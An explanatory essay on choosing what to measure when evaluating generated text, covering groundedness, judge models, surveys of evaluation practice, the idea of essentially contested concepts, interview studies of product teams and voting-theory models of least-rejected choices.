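# Groundedness and the choice of what to measure in generative AI outputs

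## Why generated text has no agreed measure of quality

People who build or buy chatbots, summarisers and translation programs need to tell whether one version generates better text than another, so they first have to choose a property to measure. One common choice is groundedness, roughly the degree to which a specified body of sources supports an output, though its exact definition is disputed. Others are fluency, coherence, usefulness and politeness. Researchers have not agreed on which of these properties make an output good or how much each should count, and several of the terms have no settled meaning.

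### One request, several good answers

Suppose a customer asks a clothing shop's chatbot, "Can I still return the jacket I bought five weeks ago?" The shop accepts unworn items within 30 days of delivery and may offer store credit after that. One good reply is "Only if it arrived in the last 30 days and you haven't worn it." Another explains that the 30 days run from delivery, so a customer who waited a week for the jacket still has two days left. A longer one gives the deadline and mentions the store credit. A shop could reasonably want any of these replies.

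Suppose the evaluator has one correct answer on file: "You can return unworn items within 30 days of delivery." If only an exact match counts, all of those good replies fail. Counting shared words is less strict but leads to a worse error, because a false reply can outscore a good one. The short reply shares three words with the answer on file ("you", "30" and "days"), while the false reply "You can return unworn items within 90 days of delivery" matches it in nine words out of ten.

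BLEU, a score devised for machine translation, measures how far the word sequences in an output overlap with those in one or more reference texts. This makes some sense for translation, where a sentence often has a limited number of acceptable renderings. In *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023), Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues doubt that it suits conversation, where a message has many possible replies. Belz, Mille and Thomson point out in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (2025) that a higher BLEU score shows only that outputs are closer to the given target texts.

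Exact matching is still the usual method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from conferences held between 2018 and 2024. About 81% used exact matching at least in part, and 41% used nothing else. This is sensible for a school arithmetic problem, whose answer is a single number, but the jacket question has no such answer.

Four terms help describe what the shop might do instead. The *construct* is the property that an evaluation sets out to measure, such as groundedness or usefulness, and nobody can observe it directly. The *measurement instrument* is whatever turns outputs into labels or scores. It could be a questionnaire, or a page of guidelines for splitting each reply into claims (statements that a reader can check separately) and marking the ones that the returns policy supports. The *metric* is the resulting number,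 here the share of supported claims. A reply that gives the right deadline and invents an offer of free return shipping would score one half. The *threshold* is the value that counts as good enough. For example, the shop might decide to launch the chatbot if 95% of claims in a trial are supported.

People who do this work often confuse the terms, particularly "criterion". For Belz and colleagues, a quality criterion is the property being assessed. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, an interview study of people who build products on language models, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) use "criteria" to mean standards of performance, such as a score above 0.95. A team asked for its criteria might therefore answer "groundedness" or "95%". Practitioners also mix up constructs and metrics. Van der Maden and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which practitioners, asked about their quality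 goals, talked about perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model.

Deciding what to measure does not guarantee a workable way to measure it. Google's NotebookLM team wanted to know whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, but found both yes-or-no ratings and rating scales inadequate.

### Consistent scores can measure the wrong thing

A chatbot like the shop's would probably use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the language model's prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. Those passages can serve as the source text against which someone checks the output, so groundedness is an obvious property to measure.

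Checking thousands of replies by hand takes a long time, so many teams use a judge model, which is a language model instructed to label or score another system's outputs. It can pick the better of two replies, or grade a single reply with or without a reference answer.

Scores need to be both reliable and valid, whether they come from people or automatic metrics. Scores are reliable if the same output gets the same score each time. Their validity depends on how well the evidence supports reading them as a measure of the intended construct. An instrument that gave every reply 0.8 would be perfectly reliable but useless. Braggaar and colleagues describe a frequent trade-off in which human ratings are closer to what readers experience but vary from person to person, while automatic metrics are consistent but may have less to do with that experience.

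Some judge models show milder versions of that extreme case. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only wording or format and should not have affected the verdict. Others changed the substance, for example by extending a claim about one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which way the correct verdict should move, so that the judges were not being checked against another model. The researchers also had each judge give a graded score and applied the cut-off themselves, which let them compare the judges at similar levels of stability. Verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

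The judges responded about 12 percentage points less often to edits that made a claim more forceful than to edits that widened its coverage. These results concern only overclaiming in science, and the 31.9% figure may not apply to groundedness. Chen and colleagues' proof still applies. It shows that stability under irrelevant edits places no upper or lower limit on sensitivity to relevant ones, so evidence of stability, however strong, cannot replace a test of sensitivity.

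A judge can also respond to a real property other than the one it is meant to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip together and one had instructions with the wrong destination. When the agents could read all of each other's messages, the hallucination rate, meaning the share of facts that a judge model flagged as contradicted, rose from 0.289 to 0.554. The error appeared to have spread through the team.

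The judge's instructions, however, were to flag any statement incompatible with the facts. If an agent wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon while the task specified Barcelona, it had caught the mistake, but the judge would count a hallucination. Rodrigues had three judge models from different companies label the saved outputs again, this time separating wrong values that an output asserted from wrong values that it attributed to someone else. The increase was 0.20 when counting mentions, but −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when counting assertions. Of the 50 teammate outputs written under full message sharing, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none asserted it. No human has checked these labels yet, and some later runs did show a small rise in assertions, so the finding of zero is provisional. The difference between the two counts is large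 enough that correcting a fair number of labels would not eliminate it, and a more capable judge with the original instructions would have produced the same misleading increase.

### Four disagreements that look like one

People who complain that quality has no agreed definition can mean quite different problems. For example, two evaluators at a clothing shop might be unable to agree on how to score its chatbot.

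Two evaluators may mean different things by the same word. Asked to check replies for correctness, one compares them with the returns policy and the other checks whether they answer the customer's question. They mark a reply that only states the 30-day rule differently, because it agrees with the policy but leaves the customer to work out the date. This is ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm.

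Evaluators who agree on what a word means may still disagree about which cases it covers. Everyone knows what "tall" means, yet there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall. This problem, called vagueness, needs a different remedy, because choosing among meanings doesn't settle borderline cases. Vagueness and disagreement over meaning often occur together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that once people have agreed that "harmful" means emotional harm, they still have to decide which cases are bad enough to qualify.

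The evaluators may also have different priorities. Both may define brevity and completeness the same way, yet one may prefer the fourteen-word reply while the other wants customers to hear about the store credit. More careful definitions would not settle this. Even if they agree on priorities and on the metric, they may still disagree about the threshold, with one content to launch at 95% supported claims and the other holding out for 99% because a false promise of a refund costs the shop money.

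Giving each meaning of a term its own name can clear up an ambiguity, and ruling on borderline cases can narrow a vague boundary. Priorities and thresholds depend on what the text is for and how serious mistakes would be, and someone has to set them.

### What surveys of evaluation practice found

In published research, people often use one word for different properties. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed two decades of papers from the main specialist conferences on generating text by computer. It found 165 papers with a human evaluation, containing 478 assessments of individual properties under 204 different names. The researchers then grouped the assessments by what people had apparently measured and found 71 distinct properties.

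So many of the names were duplicates, which is fairly harmless. Using one name for several properties does more damage. "Fluency" covered 15 different properties or combinations of properties, including grammaticality, readability and likeness to human writing, so two systems' published fluency scores may not be comparable. Belz and colleagues illustrate this with three papers from 2020. The first describes its measure only as judging fluency, the second assesses whether sentences are grammatical and well formed, and the third assesses whether both grammar and logic are correct. A grammatical but illogical sentence could therefore pass the second test and fail the third.

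Readers often can't tell what an evaluation measured because the paper doesn't define it. Of the 478 assessments, 279 had no definition, and 311 were reported without the question raters answered. Just over half of the papers defined none of the properties they measured. Even when a question is published, it can be unclear what the score represents. Howcroft and colleagues counted fifty questions that asked about two or more properties at once, such as how grammatical and readable a text is. Raters who weight those properties differently can give the same text different scores even when they agree about everything in it, and averaging their scores hides the reason.

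The figure of 71 deserves some caution. In a trial on ten papers, even the five annotators who agreed best with the rest scored only 0.25 for agreement on which property a paper had measured, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Howcroft and colleagues attribute this partly to how little the papers disclosed and partly to annotators being able to match one name to several properties. Another team might well have arrived at a different number, though it would have faced the same missing definitions.

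The review by Braggaar and colleagues covers 122 studies of dialogue systems that help a user complete a task, such as customer service chatbots, and lists 108 constructs. Few authors defined their constructs, and definitions of the same term were sometimes incompatible. Some studies used "correctness" to mean factual truth, while others used it to mean that a sentence made sense, even if it gave too little information to be relevant. One study defined coherence in terms of fluency and consistency, which other studies treat as separate constructs. To measure fluency automatically, some researchers used perplexity and others used BLEU. Perplexity depends on the utterance alone, whereas BLEU depends on its resemblance to a human reply in the same context, so a fluent but unexpected reply could do well on perplexity and badly on BLEU.

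Using language models as judges does not remove the problem. Braggaar and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which language models' fluency scores correlated better with human ratings of coherence than of fluency. Giving the models fuller definitions did not fix this, although human raters did respond to them.

Both surveys mainly cover work from before ChatGPT. One includes papers up to 2019, and the main search for the other dates from December 2021. The newer benchmark review by Bean and colleagues found definitions for 78.2% of benchmarks. That is much higher than the surveys' figures, but benchmarks are a different kind of study from human ratings, so the comparison does not establish a trend. The reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. With a written definition, readers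 know what a score refers to, but other researchers may not adopt it. Belz and colleagues have proposed a standard list of 114 quality criteria to make the names more consistent.

### Is quality an essentially contested concept?

Perhaps people keep failing to agree on a definition of quality because the concept makes agreement impossible. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that disputes over some concepts are respectable even though no argument could end them. His examples included art, democracy and social justice.

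To explain the idea, he invented a championship in a game rather like skittles. There are no points or official judges, and the champions are the team that plays best. One team works on speed, another on direction, others on height or spin. Every team has loyal supporters, and at any moment the largest and loudest crowd can hail its side as the effective champions. The other supporters keep trying to win people over because they believe their own team plays the game as it should be played, so they are disputing what counts as winning as well as who wins.

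Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind. Four of them are that it expresses approval of an achievement, that the achievement has several parts, that people can rank those parts in different orders without absurdity, and that the achievement remains open to changes nobody can predict. The quality of generated text easily meets these four. Calling a reply good is praise, a good reply has to be several things at once, and sensible people rank those things differently. Their relative importance also changes, and Braggaar and colleagues suggest that fluency may matter less and factuality more as language models replace scripted chatbots. Gallie remarked in a footnote that the last two of these four conditions make a concept ambiguous at the outset and persistently vague, which fairly describes what the surveys found.

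Gallie's fifth condition defines an essentially contested concept, but the evidence for it here is much weaker. Each party must know that others use the concept differently, have some appreciation of their reasons, and maintain its own use against theirs. A researcher who reports fluency scores without defining fluency is not defending one use of the word against another. Howcroft and colleagues had to work out the 15 senses of the word themselves, spending 25 to 30 minutes on each paper. Most researchers in that survey seem to have been using terms in different senses, quite possibly without noticing.

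The two remaining conditions separate an essentially contested concept from what Gallie called a "radically confused" one, where people argue needlessly because a single word covers two different concepts. The rival users must all trace their usage to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that competition between them helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. Skilled human writing is the best candidate for an exemplar of good text, but it is a loose one. Belz and colleagues observe that simpler output is better when the task is to simplify a text, while a story generator may need less simple output, so people judging those two systems are not applying the same standard. Competition between incompatible senses of fluency has mostly made results hard to compare.

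Gallie admitted that none of his real examples fitted his conditions perfectly and that art has no single exemplar, so a loose fit on the exemplar condition is not decisive. Failing the defining condition matters more. Most of the recorded disagreement seems to arise because authors do not specify what they are measuring, and much of it would probably disappear if they gave different properties different names and published the questions they asked raters.

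The two evaluators at the clothing shop could still prefer different replies about the jacket, even with the same policy and definitions and each knowing exactly what the other values. In this they resemble Gallie's supporters. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker and Atkinson, 2026) discusses the same predicament in medical education, where decades of reviews have produced no agreed definition of professionalism. Bowker and Atkinson argue that precision removes vagueness and analysis resolves confusion, but that ranking one good above another is a moral judgement, which more data cannot settle. Any scoring rubric captures one conception of what it assesses. Teachers still have to pass or fail trainees, so Bowker and Atkinson would have them state their working conception openly and treat pass marks as "defensible commitments, not discovered truths".

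The shop has an easier task than the medical profession because it only needs a ranking that suits one chatbot and its customers. It can choose one without deciding what good writing is in general.

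## How teams decide what to measure

The clothing shop still has to choose its ranking, and several people with different jobs would normally have a say. They could talk about "quality" for weeks without noticing that they mean different things by it.

### How one team settled on groundedness

A researcher (P15) at a company that makes case management software described a misunderstanding of this kind to van der Maden and colleagues. She had held what she called a "disambiguation session" to find out what each of her coworkers was talking about. The designers, product managers and technical staff meant the user's experience, while she and the AI engineers meant something very different.

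Eventually, she said, the group "just landed on groundedness". It was the option the product managers understood best, and they could put it as a simple question: do the documents the customer supplied support the answer?

P15 also gave a less flattering reason: groundedness was the construct her colleagues "were rejecting the least". Being easy to understand may explain why few people objected, but a construct can be clear to everyone without being anyone's preferred choice. Van der Maden and colleagues add that groundedness was not chosen for capturing quality best. That is their interpretation, as P15, in the quoted words, explains only why the group could accept it. Groundedness may still have been a sensible choice for a product that answers questions from customers' own documents.

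She also recalled that people had dismissed relevance as too hard to measure. The paper reports this remark separately from the session, so relevance may not have been one of the alternatives when groundedness was chosen.

The interviews took place between February and May 2025. The 19 participants worked on products such as legal search, voice assistants for cars and a creative writing assistant, at organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. Thirteen described alignment work, meaning workshops or conversations where colleagues tried to agree on what to evaluate and how. Ten had trouble agreeing on the objectives of an evaluation, and thirteen had trouble establishing clear constructs. Disagreements like the one at P15's company therefore seem common, at least among people who volunteer to talk about evaluation.

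The account of groundedness as the least-rejected choice comes from one participant. The paper describes "teams" that settle for a compromise, but it cites only P15 for this, and the researchers heard about the session afterwards instead of watching it. A product manager who was there might remember an enthusiastic decision. The episode shows that a team can choose groundedness this way, but not how often teams do.

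Other participants explained why agreement is difficult. One, who worked on legal document analysis, described four groups with different concerns. His employer cared most about avoiding hallucinations, the technical staff wanted to know whether the ranking system worked, and the vendor and the users might each care about something else. Another, who worked on filtering media content, found that "appropriate content" was a workable construct elsewhere but not in a music catalogue, where lyrics can contain any swear word and one artist performs under the name Child Abuse.

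Fourteen participants described breaking broad terms into something they could test. One replaced "useful" with "saves money or improves quality", and another replaced "engaging" with the quality of the storyline and the effectiveness of the interaction. These replacements are clearer, but each still combines two properties, like the fifty double questions Howcroft and colleagues counted. An assistant could save money by giving shorter, worse answers, and the team would then have to decide whether it was useful.

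### Using every metric, or inventing one

A team that cannot agree on one measure can use all of them. For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who build or study natural language generation (NLG) systems, and surveyed 61. One interviewee described trying every available metric. Another ended up with a long list because every metric had faults and none covered everything the others did. In the survey, 54% agreed that it is good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible. The share of teams that do so could be higher or lower, because this result measures opinion.

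A team that runs every metric still has to decide which results matter, for example when one version of the shop's chatbot scores better on BLEU and another scores better on perplexity. Using more metrics also makes it more likely that one will improve by chance, and a team that hasn't stated what it is trying to measure has little reason to disregard that improvement.

In the same survey, 57% of respondents said they always or often used metrics developed for other text-generation tasks. One interviewee mentioned computing BLEU, a translation metric, to evaluate language modelling.

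Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied product teams at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey with 332 responses, 182 of which covered the parts of products that use language models. In the survey, 46.5% agreed that teams tend to select metrics ad hoc, and 31.2% agreed that many teams rely on well-known metrics without considering whether these suit their product. One engineer said that his team just picked the metrics it was interested in and ran the test.

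Yet 57% had also tried defining custom metrics through repeated discussion and consultation with experts, and only 2% had tried this and found it unhelpful. Teams brainstormed about what quality meant for their product, asked linguists or researchers for advice, and revised the metrics several times. One interviewee had created a metric that scores an output on ten dimensions and combines these into a final score. Such a metric may fit the product better than BLEU, but the team still has to decide how much each dimension counts, so the disagreement over priorities remains.

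The survey measured whether people liked these methods, but Nahar and colleagues did not test whether the custom metrics were valid or worked better than the metrics they replaced. They studied a single company, and fewer than 3% of the 12,878 people they emailed replied.

Later summaries have distorted two of their other figures. Van der Maden and colleagues write that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, but 76.6% is the share of respondents who reported manual effort. They also write that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms. In the original, 36.3% of respondents agreed that many teams lack such mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently.

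### Adjusting the target to the data

What a team measures sometimes depends more on the available data than on discussion. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, between September and December 2023. Each described a past project and then worked through an imaginary one. They built models that forecast or estimate something about a patient or a student. Their work did not involve judging generated text, but they faced a similar problem. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need care, but no database records need directly. A data scientist has to choose something that is recorded, such as the cost of each patient's treatment, and have the model predict that. This stand-in is called a target variable.

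Textbooks on measurement recommend defining the construct first, then designing a test, then collecting data. Guerdan and colleagues found data scientists working largely in the other direction, starting with the data they had, trying a prediction target, looking at the results and trying another. Guerdan and colleagues call this "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand. The data scientists wanted a target that was valid, simple, easy to transfer to other places and possible to predict accurately, and that required few resources to obtain.

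These aims often conflicted. One researcher wanted to predict health complications from diabetes and began with heart disease. That proved hard to predict, so the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function. The new target was closely related to the biological measurements the model used as inputs, which made the model's success less impressive. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a model for clinical use.

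Another participant wanted to measure how engaged students were with a learning product. Combining several kinds of evidence in a statistical model gave a more valid measure, but engineers and product managers distrusted the model when it contradicted their belief that a new feature had improved engagement. The participant went back to a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data". As in P15's account, colleagues found the better measure difficult to understand, but here they also disliked its results.

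Participants were generally more flexible about validity than about predictive accuracy. One participant would continue a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a standard scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody had a comparable cut-off for validity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy can be expressed as one number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. Problems with validity can therefore be harder to establish than poor accuracy.

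Teams often borrowed a target or metric from earlier work, and this could go wrong. The director of a team that built an essay-scoring tool adopted the most prominent evaluation metric in the field. The model that scored best on that metric almost never awarded a six, the top mark, although some students would rewrite an essay dozens of times to get one. He had to find another metric that gave those students a chance of earning a six.

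Teams with imperfect data did not always lower their standards. One data scientist wanted to know whether changes to an online maths course had helped weak readers, but had reading-test scores from only a few schools. The team estimated students' reading ability from their behaviour in an early lesson, and checked the estimates against the scores it had. Another participant abandoned a model for detecting coeliac disease after realising that the data included only patients who had looked ill enough for a doctor to order a test. The model was supposed to screen all patients at a general clinic, and the data did not show how well it would work for the others.

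Evaluators of generated text have more freedom than these data scientists, because they can write new guidelines and label new outputs instead of searching old records for a column that resembles groundedness. Their labelling budget is still limited, and they could copy the check on the reading estimates. A team that can afford expert ratings for only 100 replies can use those ratings to test a cheaper measure before applying it to the rest.

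### What colleagues can understand

Others besides P15's product managers want a measure they can follow. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers, about how the city selects language models. Engineers, product owners or policymakers may take part in the decision, depending on the project, so an evaluation has to make sense to all of them, but most existing scores did not. Even technical staff were unfamiliar with well-known benchmarks, and people struggled to tell what a leaderboard score would mean for their own project.

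A simple score can still be hard to interpret. A data scientist who worked on content moderation told van der Maden and colleagues that her team had chosen the F1 score because it was the easiest way to have one number. F1 combines the share of flagged items that deserved flagging with the share of items deserving flagging that the system caught. Her colleagues could see whether the number had gone up without necessarily knowing what F1 was, but they could not tell from it whether the system was missing fewer bad posts or removing fewer harmless ones.

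Groundedness has an advantage here because it is easy to grasp. Anyone at the clothing shop can compare a reply with the returns policy and see roughly what the evaluator is asking. That makes it a good subject for a meeting, although people who understand the general question can still disagree about particular replies.

### What software can measure

Ready-made tools also make some constructs easier to measure than others. *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that Ragas and DeepEval, two software libraries for testing retrieval-augmented generation, both include metrics for answer relevancy and for faithfulness, which is closely related to groundedness. A team that installs either library can produce a faithfulness score before discussing what the product's users need.

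The same lists complicate what P15's colleagues said about relevance. Ragas was released before her interview, so software for scoring some version of relevance already existed. Her colleagues may not have known about it, or they may have meant something it did not measure, such as whether an answer helped a caseworker with the case at hand.

An existing metric may not suit a team's data. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, compared metrics from four libraries with the scores of two human evaluators on one application at the telecoms company Orange. He notes that it is hard to know in advance how relevant a metric will be to a given dataset. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who had to check systems for harms such as stereotyping and were often unable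 to use the publicly available instruments. The fact that a tool exists is therefore only weak evidence that teams use it. Teams that find nothing suitable may build their own, as one of van der Maden's participants described.

Some constructs are also easier to measure automatically. A retrieval system already holds everything a judge model needs to check groundedness, but checking whether the reply about the jacket was useful would be easier with information about whether the customer managed to return the jacket. P15's team used a judge model to check whether answers were grounded in the retrieved information, though she did not mention automation as a reason for choosing groundedness.

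In a survey at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, 50.6% of respondents had tried using language models to score subjective qualities, while 33.8% had tried establishing clear rubrics and scoring mechanisms. This gap suggests that automated scoring spread faster than agreement on what to score, though it doesn't prove that people ran judges without rubrics, because the questions were separate. The researchers also found teams using judge models for tasks where a more objective test would have been better, such as checking the syntax of generated code.

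Teams do not always automate evaluation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, through 20 case studies and a survey that covered 86 systems in use or on trial. It reports that 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. Three-quarters of teams used expert feedback or compared versions on real users instead of using formal benchmarks. The data is from April to November 2025, and automatic checking may have spread since.

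Pan and colleagues found a related pattern in what people wanted from agents. Higher productivity was a goal for 80%, and reducing risk for only 12%. Teams can measure productivity by timing a task with and without the agent, but a reduction in risk takes much longer to show. Ease of measurement might therefore influence which benefits a company pursues, though it is just as possible that agents are better at saving time than at reducing risk.

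### Deadlines and audiences

The expected audience also affects what teams measure. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 77% said that one goal of their evaluation was to report results in a paper. When asked for the top three considerations that guided their evaluations, 55% included existing standards and practices, 36% included the availability of datasets and metrics, and only 29% included maintaining performance in real use. The last figure was 12% among academics and 46% among everyone else, so the audience seems to make a considerable difference. Researchers who want reviewers to compare their system with earlier ones have good reason to report whatever the earlier papers reported, even if they doubt its value.

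A designer of voice systems for vehicles told van der Maden and colleagues that, early in a project, the aim was to make the best possible case for the idea within the company. User-centred evaluations mattered only as far as they helped make that case, because success would bring the money for proper user studies. Participant P15 mentioned compliance with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, as another reason to evaluate. The construct a team measures to persuade a manager or satisfy a regulator may not help a designer decide what to fix, and many teams struggle to act on their results.

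There is less evidence about deadlines. Zhou and colleagues expect industry teams with tight schedules to avoid slower methods, such as workshops with users, but their survey did not test this. Time pressure can also discourage automation. Nahar and colleagues found that some teams tested by hand to move quickly at first and later regretted it. No study here compares what a team chose under a deadline with what it would have chosen with more time.

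The best evidence on such constraints comes from a researcher who joined a team. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks in mid-2025 at a private university, where three developers were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The researcher attended daily meetings, read the team's messages and observed about 71 hours of work. Unlike the interview studies, this one did not depend on what people remembered or were willing to admit.

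The developers wrote their evaluation criteria with experts from the university's teaching centre, who knew what good teaching advice looked like. The experts helped to define quality, but they had little experience with AI and struggled to design criteria for it. They also grew tired of the repetitive tasks, and their time ran short. When they could not provide enough example conversations, the team turned to data augmentation, which produces additional examples from existing ones. It eventually combined the experts' views with the developers' own judgement and the scores of a judge model. This was one small team with experience of AI research, working for an institution that wanted the project to succeed. A company with a launch date might have given its experts less time.

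Teams rarely write down how they made such choices. Only six of van der Maden's 19 participants described documenting their evaluation practices. P15's team, for example, kept cards that gave each metric a standard definition across products, and recorded why it had chosen certain measurements. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of questions for people who use language models as judges, similarly asks users to state their criteria, how they selected and validated them, what the criteria miss and whose values they embed. P15's team could have truthfully answered the question about selection by writing that the product managers understood groundedness and nobody objected to it much. Later readers would then know not to take the choice as evidence that customers cared most about groundedness.

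## What follows from choosing the option rejected least

P15's colleagues accepted groundedness, but it is unclear from her account how much any of them wanted it. A group makes a *least-rejected choice* when it adopts the option that draws the fewest objections, whether or not anyone prefers it.

The option rejected least may have less support than it appears to. A first preference is the option a person would pick if the decision were theirs alone. In a compromise, people give up their first preferences for an option each considers a reasonable second best. In a consensus, everyone actively supports the option. Silence in a meeting is compatible with any of these. A designer at the clothing shop who says nothing when someone proposes measuring groundedness may love the idea, think it a fair second best, or think it useless but not worth another half-hour of discussion.

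Van der Maden and colleagues describe the choice of groundedness as a compromise, which P15's words neither confirm nor rule out. She said "they" were rejecting it the least but didn't say who "they" were. "Least" could mean that the fewest people objected or that the objections were the mildest. Either way, her wording suggests that groundedness had met some resistance too.

### Nine colleagues and four constructs

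Voting theory has a simple model of this kind of decision, called the *veto rule* or anti-plurality voting. Each person votes against one option, and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. In a real meeting, people can object to several proposals or to none, and a senior manager's objection may count for more than a junior designer's. The model is still useful because it counts only objections, not anything else people think about the options.

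Suppose the shop's chatbot team consists of three product managers, three designers and three engineers. They have to choose between usefulness, groundedness, tone and retrieval accuracy, meaning whether the software finds the right passages. People in the same job agree with each other, and everyone votes against the option they rank last. In the first case, they rank the constructs like this:

| Rank | 3 managers | 3 designers | 3 engineers |
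|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | usefulness | tone | retrieval accuracy |
| 2 | groundedness | groundedness | groundedness |
| 3 | retrieval accuracy | usefulness | tone |
| 4 | tone | retrieval accuracy | usefulness |

No one ranks groundedness first or last. Each of the other constructs gets three votes against it, so groundedness wins. It is also a good compromise, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. In a vote between groundedness and usefulness, the three managers would choose usefulness, but the six designers and engineers would choose groundedness. Groundedness would also beat tone and retrieval accuracy 6 to 3.

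In the second case, the same people have different rankings:

| Rank | 3 managers | 3 designers | 3 engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | usefulness | tone | retrieval accuracy |
| 2 | tone | retrieval accuracy | usefulness |
| 3 | groundedness | groundedness | groundedness |
| 4 | retrieval accuracy | usefulness | tone |

The votes against each construct are the same as before, so groundedness wins again. This time, however, it would lose 6 to 3 in a head-to-head vote against any of the other three constructs. Voting theorists call such an option a *Condorcet loser*, after the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet.

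Someone who knew only that nobody ranked groundedness last could not tell these two teams apart. A small number of rejections is therefore not enough to show that a team has found a good compromise.

A count that uses the whole ranking does separate the two cases. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) discusses one such count, proposed by Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. With four options, a first place earns three points, a second two and a third one. Groundedness gets 18 points in the first case, against 12 for each rival, and 9 in the second, against 15 for each rival.

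The second team would still have trouble agreeing on a replacement. Usefulness beats tone 6 to 3, tone beats retrieval accuracy 6 to 3, and retrieval accuracy beats usefulness 6 to 3, so the team could keep switching among the three indefinitely. Groundedness might start to look attractive because choosing it would end the discussion.

Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose everyone in the second case rates their first choice 10 out of 10, their second 9, their third 8 and their last 0. Groundedness then totals 72 and each of its rivals only 57, because three people rate each rival 0. If a third choice is worth 1 instead of 8, groundedness drops to 9 while the others stay at 57. So the second team may have chosen sensibly if its members could live happily with their third choice but not with their last. They would have to say so, because neither the objections nor the rankings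 contain that information.

### How often does the veto rule go wrong?

The second case needs at least four options. With three, anyone who does not rank groundedness last can put at most one rival above it, so a team of nine such people can have at most nine preferences for a rival over groundedness. For groundedness to lose to both rivals, five people would have to prefer the first rival and five the second, which requires ten.

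With three options, a Condorcet loser can win under the veto rule if fewer people rank it last than rank either of the others last. Doi and Nakamura reproduce earlier calculations of how often this happens with 101 voters. When a Condorcet loser exists, the probability that it wins is 0.045 under the veto rule, 0.047 under plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, and zero under Borda's rule. These probabilities depend on assumptions about how voters' rankings vary, which may not fit a team in which each profession votes as a bloc. They suggest that the second case is a risk to check for but probably not the normal result.

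Counting objections sometimes works better than counting first preferences. Borda gave an example with 21 voters and three options. Eight voters rank them A > B > C, seven rank them B > C > A, and six rank them C > B > A. A has the most first places, even though 13 voters rank it last. Nobody ranks B last, so B wins under the veto rule, and it also beats each of the others in a direct comparison. Doi and Nakamura prove that plurality and the veto rule each have failures that the other avoids. The same is true of any two rules that award points by rank, provided that neither is Borda's.

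*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) explains that the veto rule never selects an option that a majority ranks last. But it can pass over an option that a majority ranks first. If five of the nine colleagues rank usefulness first and the other four rank it last, usefulness gets four votes against it and loses to any option that gets fewer.

Long lists weaken the guarantee, because a team could rank groundedness ninth out of ten constructs without anyone voting against it. If the team added an absurd option that everyone ranked last, such as the number of exclamation marks in a reply, no serious construct would receive a vote against it, and the team could not use the veto rule to choose among the serious ones. A report that nobody objected to groundedness is more informative if it also lists the alternatives.

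### Does this way of choosing favour ambiguous words?

The argument so far assumes that everyone knows what the four words mean. If they do not, choosing the option rejected least might have a worse fault, because it would favour ambiguous words, which are poor things to measure. People reject options that conflict with their aims, but each person can read their own aim into an ambiguous word, so nobody has a reason to reject it.

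People may reject what conflicts with their aims, but they have other reasons too. P15's colleagues dismissed relevance because it was too hard to measure, an objection that doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted relevant answers. People may also reject a word because it is unclear. P15 and another participant described the broad concepts their teams began with as "fluffy", though still critical. An engineer who has to write the instructions for a judge model has good reason to object to a fluffy word, even if a manager does not.

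There is some indirect evidence that people read their own aims into a word. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated an experiment on false consensus, the tendency to overestimate how many others would do as we do. Some 7,200 participants read about a situation in a supermarket, said which of two things they would do, and estimated how many other people would choose each. Those who chose the first option thought that 69% of people would choose it, compared with 43% among those who chose the second. A second scenario, about a traffic ticket, produced similar results, with estimates of 72% and 49%. People who expect others to act as they would may also expect others to mean what they mean, but the experiment did not test how people interpret words.

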